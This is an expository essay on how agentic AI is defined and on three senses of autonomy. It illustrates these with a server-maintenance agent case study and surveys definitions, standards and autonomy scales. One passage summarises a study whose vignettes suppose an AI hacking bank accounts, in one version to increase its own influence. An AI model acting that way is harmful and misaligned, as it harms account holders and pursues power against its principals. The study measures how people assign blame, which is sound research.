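# Definitions of agentic AI and the autonomy they presuppose

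## What people call agentic AI

Agentic AI refers to artificial intelligence systems that pursue a task by taking actions, often many in a row, without a person directing each one. Today the term nearly always refers to systems built on a language model, a network trained to produce text from text. Engineers connect the model to other software so that its text can trigger a web search, change a file or restart a server. Some people apply the term to any software that operates other systems without step-by-step human direction, some reserve it for systems that learn and adapt, and some use it to mean several agents working together. Neither researchers nor public bodies have settled on one definition, and the older word "agent" never had a settled definition either.

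### One agent at work

Companies already use such systems to keep servers running. Lehrburger and He (2026) built a small one at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and published a record of its work in *The site reliability agent*. They set up a simulation on one computer: a database, a web service that reads from it, a program that sends the service a steady stream of requests, and a monitoring system. They then broke the service by cutting the number of connections it could hold open to the database from 20 to 1, so that requests queued behind the single connection and timed out. They gave the agent the sort of request an on-call engineer receives, telling it that users were reporting errors and asking it to find the cause without fixing anything yet.

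The *model* in this run was Claude Opus 4.6. A model by itself only returns text, so it needs a *scaffold* (also called a "harness"), ordinary software that passes it inputs, runs the actions it requests and returns the results. The available actions are *tools*, functions outside the model that the scaffold can run. Lehrburger and He supplied twelve, including tools for querying metrics, reading logs, editing configuration files, running commands and writing up the incident.

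The model, scaffold and tools work in a cycle called the *agent loop*. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the server agent works the same way. The scaffold first builds a prompt from its standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request. The model then outputs either a final message or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The prompt gets longer as the loop runs, but the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, don't change.

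In the server run, the model first requested a health summary and the recent alerts and deployments. The results showed 5.7 errors per second on one service, against a normal 0.1 to 0.2, and a deployment seconds earlier labelled "Reduce DB connection pool size for staging parity". The model then requested four more metric queries, two configuration files and the logs, wrote a report naming the pool size as the cause, and stopped for approval. After the user approved in a second message, the model edited the file, restarted the service, checked the result and wrote a post-mortem.

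The agent could act only within its *privileges*, the permissions that let an agent read, change or run something. Its editing tool could reach only one directory, and its command tool accepted only commands for Docker, the program that ran the simulated servers. Before an edit or a restart, a separate script checked that the pool size was between 5 and 100 and blocked the action if it was not. Ordinary code enforced these limits regardless of what text the model produced.

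The loop also needs a *stopping condition*. In Bolin's account, it ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user, which doesn't guarantee that the problem is fixed. The last error rate that the server agent reported was 6.9 per second, no better than before the repair. The agent still declared the incident over because the logs showed mostly successful responses. That was probably right, since the metric averages over the previous minute and would lag behind a real recovery. But the loop ended because the model wrote a closing message, and the errors had not yet stopped. Google's engineers chose a different condition for AI Operator, an agent that has run on thousands of real incidents. According to *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, AI Operator waits for a set period after each attempted repair. If the alert clears, the loop ends. If not,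 the system investigates again, and when it cannot find the cause, it hands the incident to a person.

Lehrburger and He call their request in the server run deliberately vague and stress that the agent chose its own path. The agent did choose its own queries, but the request listed where to look, the standing instructions laid out a seven-step investigation, and the second message spelled out the repair in four steps. Readers could fairly call the agent either autonomous or closely supervised.

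### Six systems that are hard to sort

A definition is easier to understand when one tries it on particular systems, and six will do for most purposes:

- A thermostat senses the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off by a fixed rule.
- A nightly backup script copies files to another machine at a set hour and then exits.
- A recommender retrained on clicks picks what to show people, and its weights change as their clicks come in.
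- A chatbot without tools answers in text and can change nothing outside the conversation.
- A server-maintenance agent with fixed weights works like the one above, and its model is the same after a job as before it.
- The same agent with persistent memory also keeps stored text or data that it carries from one task to later ones, again without any change to its weights.

The agent with memory is not hypothetical. OpenAI's *Build an SRE agent for incident response* contains instructions for an agent with a tool that searches a file of past outages. In the sample investigation, that file yields an earlier incident with the same kind of connection failure. (This agent can only propose a repair, and a person decides on it.)

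The features people associate with agents do not always occur together. The thermostat and the backup script can run for years without direction, but neither selects among different ways of doing its job. The script may well have permission to read every file on a machine, which is more access than many language-model agents get. The recommender changes with experience more than anything else on the list, but it only chooses items for a page. A chatbot without tools can write a sound plan for repairing a server but cannot carry out any of it. The two maintenance agents may differ only by one file of notes, and people disagree about whether adding to such a file counts as learning.

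### "Agent" before language models

These difficulties are older than the current technology. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces the use of "agent" in AI to a 1973 paper by Carl Hewitt and two colleagues. About twenty years later, Hewitt said that "what is an agent?" was as embarrassing a question for people who built agents as "what is intelligence?" was for the rest of AI.

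In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) held that disagreement over what "agent" means hardly mattered if people were building useful systems. But they worried that without any discussion the word might become a "noise" term, open to abuse and misuse. They therefore separated a weak notion of agency, which they thought fairly uncontroversial, from a stronger one.

On the weak notion, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

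- *Autonomy*: it operates without the direct intervention of humans or others, and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- *Social ability*: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language.
- *Reactivity*: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there.
- *Pro-activeness*: besides responding, it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals.

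The list does not include learning. Wooldridge and Jennings suggested picturing an agent as a UNIX-like process (a program running alongside others on a computer) with these four properties. One of their examples was the "softbot" by Oren Etzioni and colleagues, which used typed system commands to inspect and change a computer. The softbot was similar to the server-maintenance agent, except that it had no language model.

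The strong notion adds concepts that people normally apply to one another, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings treat this largely as a question of useful description rather than a claim about machine minds. In an example they borrow from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, a light switch can be consistently described as an agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to, but this description is no help because we already have a simpler mechanical one. They conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires beliefs, desires and the like. A thermostat fails that test. The server-maintenance agent plausibly passes, since an engineer with a copy of every weight would still find it easier to explain the run by what the agent was trying to do. This definition has the awkward result that a system's status depends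 partly on how well the person describing it understands the mechanism.

A year later Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, tried to distinguish agents from software in general. They reviewed ten definitions, plus an internet FAQ that left the term undefined, and suspected that each definition, like their own, had grown out of the examples its author had in mind. They repeatedly used a payroll program as a test case. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook had defined an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser pointed out that if input counts as sensing and output as acting, every program is an agent under this definition, including the payroll program.

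Franklin and Graesser's own definition has more conditions. An autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", in a way that affects what it will sense later. The payroll program fails because its output does not normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then lies dormant until someone calls it again. The thermostat meets every condition, which Franklin and Graesser accepted, remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes".

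Franklin and two colleagues built Sumpy, a program that ran in a UNIX file system, compressing and backing up files and pausing when the machine was busy. Franklin and Graesser counted its backup component as an agent in its own right because it ran continuously and affected what it sensed next. A nightly backup script does the same job but, like a payroll program, seems to fall outside their definition. They accepted this result, holding that a program's task does not determine whether it is an agent. Their definition also did not require learning, though agents that learned formed a subclass.

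In *Intelligent Agents*, a 1999 textbook chapter, Wooldridge wrote that learning is extremely important for some applications and undesirable for others. He counted thermostats and simple background programs as agents, but reserved the term "intelligent agent" for systems that are reactive, pro-active and social.

### How "agentic" spread

*Dictionary.com's 2025 Word of the Year Is…* (2025), which shortlisted "agentic", traces the word to psychology and sociology, where it described the human capacity to act independently and make choices. The AI sense took hold as language models acquired tools. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), written for the research lab of the French data protection authority, describes how this happened with ChatGPT, which only generated text at its release in November 2022. It gained web browsing in March 2023 and custom "agents" in November 2023, though these were at first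 little more than saved instructions. In June 2025 it gained support for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside applications.

*From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) dates the widespread use of "agentic AI" from late 2023 and notes that earlier work on language-model agents used other names. According to Darous, web searches for "AI agent" and "agentic AI" had been climbing since late 2022 but rose sharply only from November 2024. The phrase probably caught on among specialists about a year before it did among the general public.

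The word "agent" had come to mean many different things. The programmer Simon Willison asked people on Twitter to define it, received 211 definitions, and used a language model to sort them into 13 groups. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) also describes business people who use the word to mean a replacement for a human employee. Researchers were not much more consistent. Bent compares two papers from a prominent AI conference that both centre on "agents". One linked several language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other trained agents by trial and error to play hide and seek.

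### What a definition is for

The disagreement arises partly because people want definitions for different purposes, one of which is to describe usage. Dictionaries do this, and so does the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), which collects the features that existing definitions cite most often. Such a definition succeeds if it matches what people say, even where their usage is confused. Many people call a chatbot without tools a "conversational agent", so an accurate description of usage has to include it.

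Researchers want to sort systems so that they can compare results. Bent complains that the makers of rival benchmarks each test whatever they assume an agent is, and proposes three minimum requirements: lasting effects on an environment, goal-directed behaviour and some awareness of the environment's state. These requirements exclude basic chatbots, which a record of usage would have to include. Researchers can also tolerate a definition with unclear boundaries. Franklin and Graesser expected theirs to fail in borderline cases, and they quoted Russell and Norvig's view that the notion of an agent is "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization".

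A legislator or regulator setting the scope of a rule needs much of what Russell and Norvig disclaimed. Operators must be able to tell in advance, from facts available to them, whether the rule applies to their systems, and it should cover roughly the systems that are dangerous. Franklin and Graesser's definition would cover every thermostat. A definition based on current usage would change with marketing, and a company might escape the rule by renaming a product. Conversely, a definition limited to systems that can spend money or alter live servers might suit a regulator perfectly but be useless to a scientist who studies planning in simulated worlds, which have neither.

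Most definitions of agentic AI use the word "autonomy". Wooldridge found a consensus that autonomy was central to agency but little agreement on anything else, and admitted that autonomy was itself hard to define. It can mean independence from the person operating a system, independence from what the designer built in, or freedom to set goals.

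## Autonomy from an operator, from a designer and in choosing goals

Calling a system autonomous leaves out what it is autonomous from. Castelfranchi (1995) argued in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* that autonomy is a relation, meaning that a system is autonomous *from* something, such as the stimuli around it or other agents that might influence it. In a later lecture, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) defined the relation more fully: X is autonomous from Y, in a given context, for achieving a given goal. For example, a server-maintenance agent can be autonomous from the on-call engineer when it reads logs but not when it restarts a service, while depending on its developer for nearly everything it knows. People who disagree about whether such an agent is autonomous often have different Ys in mind.

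### Working without an operator

Robotics researchers usually use "autonomy" to mean the ability to operate for a long time without a human operator. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) builds on this and defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer has designed it to work without user involvement, which can range from direct control to light supervision. *Autonomy from the operator*, then, is the extent to which a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps.

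Feng and colleagues chose the word "designed" because they regard autonomy as the developer's decision, not a by-product of capability. They imagine one agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same, and show how it could work under five arrangements, from one where the user does the planning to one where the user only watches. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

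The "user" in this definition need not be a person. If someone asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent, the chatbot is the medical agent's user. An agent that checks every step with another agent therefore has little autonomy under this definition, even if no human knows what either is doing. Using the definition to assess human oversight requires counting only people as users.

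Defining autonomy as independence from an operator also conflates what a system may do with what it can do. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, distinguish *self-directedness*, which is freedom from outside control, from *self-sufficiency*, which is the capability to take care of oneself. Neither guarantees the other. NASA had a sizeable team of engineers micromanage its early Mars rovers, despite their advanced capabilities for acting alone, because failure would have been so expensive. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities warrant. The server agent that Lehrburger and He tested was free to declare its incident over while the reported error rate was still high, but that freedom does not show whether it was competent to make the decision.

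Feng and colleagues' definition measures only self-directedness. That is reasonable for describing how closely a user supervises an agent, but a high score doesn't show that the agent can cope alone. Self-sufficiency also depends on the situation. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that a home thermostat isn't built to work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica, and consider "autonomous system" a misnomer because nothing, not even a person, performs competently in every task and situation.

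### Going beyond what the designer built in

Russell and Norvig's textbook defines an agent so broadly that nearly every program qualifies, but its definition of autonomy is much more demanding. In the 1995 edition, they call a system autonomous "to the extent that its behavior is determined by its own experience". They imagine a clock whose manufacturer knew that its owner would fly to Australia on a certain date and built in a mechanism to turn the hands at the right moment. The clock would show the correct time, but the intelligence would seem to belong to its designer. In a footnote, they acknowledge that "autonomous" has also come to mean something like not being under a human's immediate control, and say they are using the word in a stronger sense.

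A later edition of the textbook instead defines a lack of autonomy, saying that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own percepts (what it takes in through its sensors). Russell and Norvig's discussion of lookup tables in the 1995 edition makes clear that reacting to its surroundings does not by itself give a system autonomy. They describe an agent that records everything it has perceived and looks up the right action in a huge table that the designer filled in beforehand. They hold that this agent has no autonomy at all, even though it constantly attends to its percepts, because the designer has already worked out the best action for every case. Autonomy depends on whether experience changes how the system responds. *Autonomy from the designer* is the extent to which a system's behaviour comes from its own experience rather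 than from what its maker built in.

They value this kind of autonomy for a practical reason: behaviour that relies on built-in assumptions fails when those assumptions are wrong. They illustrate this with two insects whose behaviour depends on assumptions built in by evolution. A dung beetle plugs the entrance of its nest with a ball of dung. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle continues to the nest and makes the motions of plugging it anyway. The female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and comes out to fetch the caterpillar. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again, and she will do this dozens of times without changing the plan. Similarly, a vacuum-cleaning agent that learns where dirt tends to appear will do better than one that can't.

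Russell and Norvig don't require an agent to be completely autonomous from the start, because without built-in knowledge or experience it could only act at random. They compare the designer's initial help to the reflexes that keep an animal alive long enough to learn. The roboticist Luc Steels took a similar position. Luck and d'Inverno report in *Autonomy* that he required an autonomous system to be automatic and also able to form and adapt its behaviour while operating. By this definition, most robots are automatic but not autonomous, because they are not independent of their designers' control.

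Language models make this definition harder to apply than it was in 1995. The server agent's model acquired its knowledge in training, not from rules that someone wrote. But the developer ran the training, and the weights were fixed before the agent read its first log file. If everything fixed before deployment counts as built in, the agent's autonomy from its designer extends only to what it learns during a job, and perhaps to what it keeps afterwards in a file of notes.

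### Having goals of one's own

A system could work unsupervised and learn a great deal while still doing only what other people want. Castelfranchi's 1995 paper therefore distinguishes executive autonomy, which concerns how a system carries out a task, from motivational autonomy, which requires it to have goals of its own. In a commentary that Duch, Tan and Franklin (2012) published in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, Castelfranchi uses "goal autonomy" for a system "guided by its own internal motives". A system that executes orders doesn't qualify, even if it has some freedom over the timing and means. *Autonomy in goals* is the extent to which a system sets or revises its own objectives.

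Autonomy in choosing goals depends largely on where the goals come from. Castelfranchi's 2011 lecture lists several origins: a designer can fix a goal, someone can impose it from outside, and a system can learn it, adopt it from another agent or discover it by reasoning. Goals discovered by reasoning are instrumental, meaning the system arrives at them by planning how to reach another goal. The server agent did this when it set out to read the recent deployments. It chose that step itself, but as a means to the diagnosis a user had asked for, so the step is evidence only of executive autonomy.

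An agent that adopts a goal, unlike one that has a goal imposed on it, has some motive of its own for doing so and could have declined. It can therefore serve others and still be autonomous in its goals. Language models decline some requests, but largely because their developers trained them to, so it is hard to say whether the motive is the models' own or their developers'.

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, give the most exact version of the idea. They wrote their definitions in Z, a specification language based on set theory, and each definition adds one component to the one before:

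- An *object* has a set of actions it is capable of and a set of attributes, which are features that something could in principle perceive.
- An *agent* is an object together with at least one goal, and a goal is a state of affairs to bring about in the environment.
- An *autonomous agent* is an agent together with at least one motivation, and a motivation is a desire or preference that can give rise to goals.

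On this account, an agent doesn't have to be intelligent or able to move. An unused coffee cup on a table is only an object, but it becomes an agent when someone fills it with coffee, because it then serves that person's goal of storing the coffee. The cup can never be an autonomous agent because it can't produce a goal. Motivations, unlike goals, don't describe a state of the world. Greed, for example, is a motivation that might produce the goal of robbing a bank.

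Luck and d'Inverno use motivations to avoid an infinite regress in which every agent gets its goals from another agent. Some agents must generate their own goals from motivations, and these are the autonomous ones. By this definition, programmers are autonomous agents, but the ordinary programs they write are agents without autonomy.

Luck and d'Inverno's example of an autonomous machine is less convincing. They describe a factory robot with three motivations: achievement (fitting tyres to cars), hunger (keeping up its power) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). When its battery runs low, the robot drops the goal of fitting tyres and generates the goal of recharging. But an engineer could produce the same behaviour with a rule to recharge when the battery falls below a set level, and few people would call that rule a desire. They leave open how motivations generate goals, so their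 framework offers no way to tell a motivation from a high-priority rule. Even if the robot does have motivations, it has autonomy in choosing goals but hardly any from its designer, who chose all three.

They also hold that autonomy is absolute, meaning that a system either has it or doesn't. In their later paper they call this the strong view and contrast it with a weak view, which treats autonomy as just independence, a matter of degree. They accept independence as a useful approximation in practice. They also see a danger in strong autonomy, because nobody can control it from outside. Engineers can only choose the system's motivations beforehand, and Luck and d'Inverno warn against building such systems to control tanks or missiles.

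People who judge responsibility for harm may care less about autonomy in goals than these theorists do. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave participants a story in which an AI system hacked bank accounts, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how far the AI and its user had each caused the losses. When the user had ordered the hacking, the average was 62 for the AI and 82 for the user. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack, the averages changed substantially, to about 80 and 51. In a third version, the AI also set the goal, seeking money to increase its influence. The averages were then 78 and 48, and the AI's score did not differ significantly from its score in the second version. Just over 50 people read each version, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Participants may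 also have already blamed the AI so much for choosing a crime unprompted that they had little room to blame it more.

Philosophers often mean something stricter by autonomy, which comes from the Greek for "self" and "law". For Immanuel Kant, people are autonomous when they govern themselves by principles that they could will as law for everyone. Someone ruled by their own cravings is not autonomous, even if nobody interferes with them. None of the AI definitions above requires autonomy in Kant's sense. Luck and d'Inverno's comes closest because it requires goals that arise from within, but goals that arise from greed would meet that requirement. Kant would have considered a person driven by greed clearly heteronomous, the opposite of autonomous.

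### The thermostat and the backup script

A thermostat has a great deal of autonomy from its operator, since it can run for years without instruction once someone has set the dial. Bradshaw and colleagues grant it an admirable degree of both self-directedness and self-sufficiency for its limited job, at least until it goes out of calibration. But it has no autonomy from its designer, who decided in advance how it would respond to each temperature reading, just as the lookup-table agent's designer did for each percept. Experience doesn't change those responses. The thermostat has no autonomy in choosing goals either, since the resident picks the temperature.

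The backup script runs while everyone is asleep, so it too has a great deal of autonomy from its operator. It is less self-sufficient than the thermostat. If the destination disk fills up, a simple script will fail every night until a person steps in, much as the sphex wasp keeps repeating her check. The script has no autonomy from its designer, because its past runs don't affect what it does next, and none in choosing goals, because an administrator chose the files and the hour.

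So a system can have nearly complete autonomy of one kind and none of the other two. The other combinations also occur. The recommender retrained on clicks learns much of its behaviour from experience, but its makers chose its measure of success. The maintenance agent with persistent memory might learn from every outage and still wait for an engineer to approve each command, which would give it some autonomy from its designer and little from its operator. A system that proposed its own projects but needed permission to start them would have autonomy in choosing goals while under close supervision.

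### Autonomous and automated

The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) reserves the word "autonomy" for something close to autonomy in choosing goals. It defines an autonomous system as one that can modify "its intended domain of use or goal without external intervention, control or oversight". An automated system is one that "under specified conditions, functions without human intervention", so a system that is autonomous only from its operator counts as automated. The thermostat and the backup script are automated in this sense, and so is a driverless car that can't decide to do something other than carry passengers.

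The standard also defines heteronomy as operation "under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight". Some systems are neither heteronomous nor autonomous, such as a forgotten script that nobody monitors but that can't change its purpose. The definition of an AI system refers to outputs for "human-defined objectives", so a system that was autonomous in the full sense, having replaced its objectives with new ones, would fit it awkwardly.

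Few people outside standards committees use the word this way, and legislators don't always do so. *Autonomous systems*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, compares the ISO/IEC definition with the one in the European Union's machinery regulation. Under the regulation, a mobile machine is autonomous if it has a mode in which it maintains all its essential safety functions, within its area of operation, "without permanent interaction of an operator". A driverless tractor can therefore be autonomous under European law but only automated under the international standard. bidt also objects that a machine that lost an essential safety function would no longer count as autonomous under the regulation, when it would be more natural to say that it was no longer safe.

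### Does an agent have to be autonomous?

Many people think that agency includes autonomy. Wooldridge and Jennings put autonomy first among the properties of an agent, and Luck and d'Inverno observe that many researchers consider the phrase "autonomous agent" a tautology. In *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ranisch and Salloch (2026) describe two philosophical accounts of agency that also include autonomy. Leonard Dung includes it in an "agency profile" along with goal-directedness, efficacy, planning and intentionality, while Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders require autonomy, interactivity and adaptability.

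If autonomy is part of the definition of an agent, no argument is necessary, but nobody who defines agents differently has a reason to agree. An argument that doesn't assume its conclusion would have to go roughly like this:

1. An agent acts in pursuit of goals.
2. To act in pursuit of a goal, a system must select its own actions in the light of that goal and its circumstances.
3. A system that selects its own actions is not under anyone else's control.
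4. A system that is not under anyone else's control is autonomous.
5. Therefore every agent is autonomous.

Most writers on AI would accept the first premise in some form. The second is plausible for language-model agents but excludes some things that others call agents, such as Luck and d'Inverno's coffee cup. In Russell and Norvig's lookup-table agent, the designer arguably did the selecting.

The third premise is the weakest, as two examples from Feng and colleagues show. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention for an action and carry it out, where "intention" means only an impetus to act. Their first agent can only call a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background and processes large numbers of calculations unsupervised, so it has little agency and much autonomy. Their second agent has more agency because it has many tools, but less autonomy because it deliberately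 keeps asking its user for feedback. It selects its own actions, but its user can redirect it at any point, so an agent that selects its own actions can still be under someone else's control.

The calculator agent example is open to two objections. Feng and colleagues judge the agent's agency by its tools, but the number of tools is a poor guide, since one unrestricted command line gives an agent more power than fifty read-only searches. One could also deny that something that only does sums forms any intention, even in their thin sense. But then it would have no agency and still run unsupervised, which would make the gap between its agency and its autonomy even larger.

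The pair shows that agency and autonomy can vary separately, but not that a system could have agency with no autonomy from its operator. The agent that keeps asking still decides what to propose and when to ask, and if its user dictated every keystroke, it would be hard to see what made it an agent. A weak version of the conclusion therefore holds: an agent needs some latitude in how it carries out a task. The fourth premise can't extend this to the other kinds of autonomy, because it doesn't specify whom the system is autonomous from. The lookup-table agent has no autonomy from its designer, and ordinary programs in Luck and d'Inverno's framework have no goals of their own, but both are agents under their respective definitions. ISO/IEC likewise define an AI agent as an "automated entity" that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals, and don't require it to be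 autonomous in the standard's sense.

For Feng and colleagues, the distinction matters because it gives people two separate ways to govern an agent. Suppose a company worries that its server-maintenance agent will restart the wrong machine. It can take away the restart tool, which reduces the agent's agency and works even when nobody is watching. Or it can require an engineer to approve each restart, which reduces the agent's autonomy but keeps the tool available. Approval protects the servers only if the engineer reads the request before approving it.

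The OECD's definition of an AI system, revised in 2023, includes systems that only make predictions or recommendations, and it treats autonomy as a matter of degree. Under this definition, a forecasting model that takes no action can have autonomy, whether or not it counts as an agent. In a 2024 memorandum, the OECD explained this autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement. A recommender that retrains itself overnight could therefore qualify because it learns unattended, and a maintenance agent with fixed weights could qualify because it acts unattended. Of the two, only the recommender would be moving away from the behaviour its makers had tested.

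## Whether autonomy comes in degrees, and how it is measured

The OECD treats autonomy as a matter of degree, while Luck and d'Inverno hold that a system either has it or doesn't. Most people who write about AI agents agree with the OECD, and they grade agents in one of two ways. Some place every agent on a single scale from close supervision to no supervision. Others score each agent on several dimensions, only one of which is autonomy.

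### Ladders

Feng and colleagues name the levels of their ladder after the role left to the user. They illustrate all five with the same request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022:

- *Operator* (level 1): The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code.
- *Collaborator* (level 2): The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over the agent's share at any time.
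- *Consultant* (level 3): The agent plans and works for long stretches, and asks the user which literature to pursue. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over.
- *Approver* (level 4): The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off on a consequential action.
- *Observer* (level 5): The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

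Feng and colleagues want outside bodies to issue "autonomy certificates" based on these levels. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A developer who added a tool for changing a database would have to renew the certificate, because the tool creates new situations where the agent ought to ask.

The OECD's 2026 paper on agentic AI has a shorter scale of "action autonomy", which the marketing news site PPC Land describes. With no-action autonomy, a system makes recommendations and a person decides whether to act. With low-action autonomy, it proposes an action and proceeds only if a person approves. With medium-action autonomy, it acts unless a person stops it, and with high-action autonomy, it acts without any human involvement. These levels concern only who can permit or prevent an action, whereas Feng and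 colleagues also consider who does the planning.

### Profiles

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit and colleagues, 2023) grades systems on the complexity of their goals, the complexity of their environment, their adaptability and how independently they carry out tasks. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) uses a radar chart of very similar dimensions to compare ChatGPT with a model that only segments images, though it places both systems on the chart by judgement rather than measurement.

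Other papers use different dimensions. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan et al., 2023) also has four, including long-term planning and directness of impact, meaning how far a system affects the world without a person in between. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses autonomy, efficacy (the power to change the environment), goal complexity and generality.

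Bent combines a profile with an entry test. A system must first meet Bent's three minimum requirements, one of which is having lasting effects on its environment. Bent then grades it as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions:

- *Environmental interaction* runs from a fixed set of actions to new combinations of actions in unfamiliar surroundings.
- *Goal-directed behaviour* runs from adapting a single objective to forming abstract goals and revising them.
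- *Temporal coherence* runs from short-term memory to layered records of past work that inform later decisions.
- *Learning and adaptation* runs from occasional retraining to continuous learning that carries over to new areas.
- *Autonomy* runs from following preset fallbacks when something goes wrong to devising new solutions for failures that nobody foresaw.

Bent grades both a robot vacuum cleaner and a language-model personal assistant as intermediate in autonomy. The vacuum cleaner works alone and returns to its charger when the battery is low. The assistant, which can book travel and make telephone calls in its owner's name, handles routine tasks alone but needs confirmation for significant decisions. Autonomy alone does not distinguish the two, but the profile also grades environmental interaction and goals, where the assistant is intermediate and the vacuum cleaner is only at the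 threshold.

The drawback of this extra detail is that profiles often don't produce a ranking. If one agent learns more and another acts more independently, someone has to decide which matters more before calling either one more agentic. A regulator would have to make that decision before setting a threshold.

The three levels of Bent's autonomy dimension depend mainly on how well a system recovers from errors, which is close to what Bradshaw and colleagues call self-sufficiency. Feng and colleagues' scale instead measures self-directedness, the freedom a developer has given the agent. An incompetent agent that never consults anyone would score high on their scale and low on Bent's dimension.

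### One agent on three scales

Suppose the server-maintenance agent can read logs, edit a configuration file and restart a service. The first four rows below differ only in their approval settings. The last two rows keep the third row's approval settings and change only the tools. The right-hand column uses Bent's dimension of environmental interaction.

| Set-up | User's role | Action autonomy | Environmental interaction |
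|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer approves every command | No clear match | Low | Intermediate |
| Engineer approves only edits and restarts | Approver (4) | Low for repairs, high for reading | Intermediate |
| No approvals, engineer watches with an off-switch | Observer (5) | Medium | Intermediate |
| No approvals, nobody on duty | Observer (5) | High | Intermediate |
| As in row three, but the tools can only read | Observer (5) | None | Not an agent |
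| As in row three, but with an unrestricted command line | Observer (5) | Medium | Advanced |

The agent in the first row is hard to place on Feng and colleagues' scale. They hold that an agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, which suggests level 1. But at level 1 the user does the planning, and here the agent plans and the engineer only approves or rejects. In the second row, the same agent is at the second-highest level of their scale and, for its repairs, at the second-lowest level of the OECD's.

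Approval settings make no difference to environmental interaction. They make only a small difference to Bent's autonomy dimension, since an agent does not get better at recovering from errors when an engineer stops checking its commands. Tools have the opposite pattern. Feng and colleagues' level stays at 5 whether the agent can only read logs or can delete the whole disk, because they treat tools as a matter of agency, not autonomy. The OECD's level rises when the agent first gains the power to change something, but does not rise further as the agent gains more power.

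Feng and colleagues' scale and the OECD's can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. One agent might read logs every night and email a report, with no way for anyone to redirect it, while another has an unrestricted command line but needs approval for each change. Feng and colleagues would put the log reader at level 5 and the command-line agent at level 4. On the OECD's scale, the log reader has no action autonomy and the command-line agent has some. Most engineers would worry more about the command-line agent, since one careless approval could wipe a server. A level of supervision is therefore a poor guide to danger unless it comes with a list of what the agent can change, which Feng and colleagues' certificates would include.

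### Objections to levels

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that autonomy does not come in levels. A language model on its own runs once and returns text, and it becomes part of an agent when a developer puts it in an agent loop. They regard this as a difference in kind. In their view, laws that refer to "varying levels of autonomy", such as the European Union's AI Act, wrongly put chatbots and agents on one spectrum and distinguish them only by how far a human is present.

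Removing human supervision does not turn a chatbot into an agent. A chatbot without tools could run unattended for a year and would not change any files.

But loops still differ. One may only be able to search a database while another can write to it. One may stop after three tool calls and another after several hundred, and an engineer may check every call or none. Osmond and Jego describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the function call, which allows for degrees, since a developer can require confirmation for restarts but not for log queries. They also object that some definitions cover only "Level 4 or 5" systems and so exempt risky "Level 3" agents, an objection that is hard to make without assuming that autonomy has levels. The loop may well mark a difference in kind between agents and chatbots, but agents also differ from each other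 in degree. Bent's framework accommodates both, with an entry test followed by grades.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, had rejected levels of autonomy in 2012 for another reason. Its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* found that the scales then in use did little to help designers because they focused on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. The scales also suggested that a machine is at one level at a time, when it may carry out some functions alone while a person controls others. The board recommended that the department replace levels with a statement of which decisions belong to the person and which to the machine, and allow that division to change between phases of a mission.

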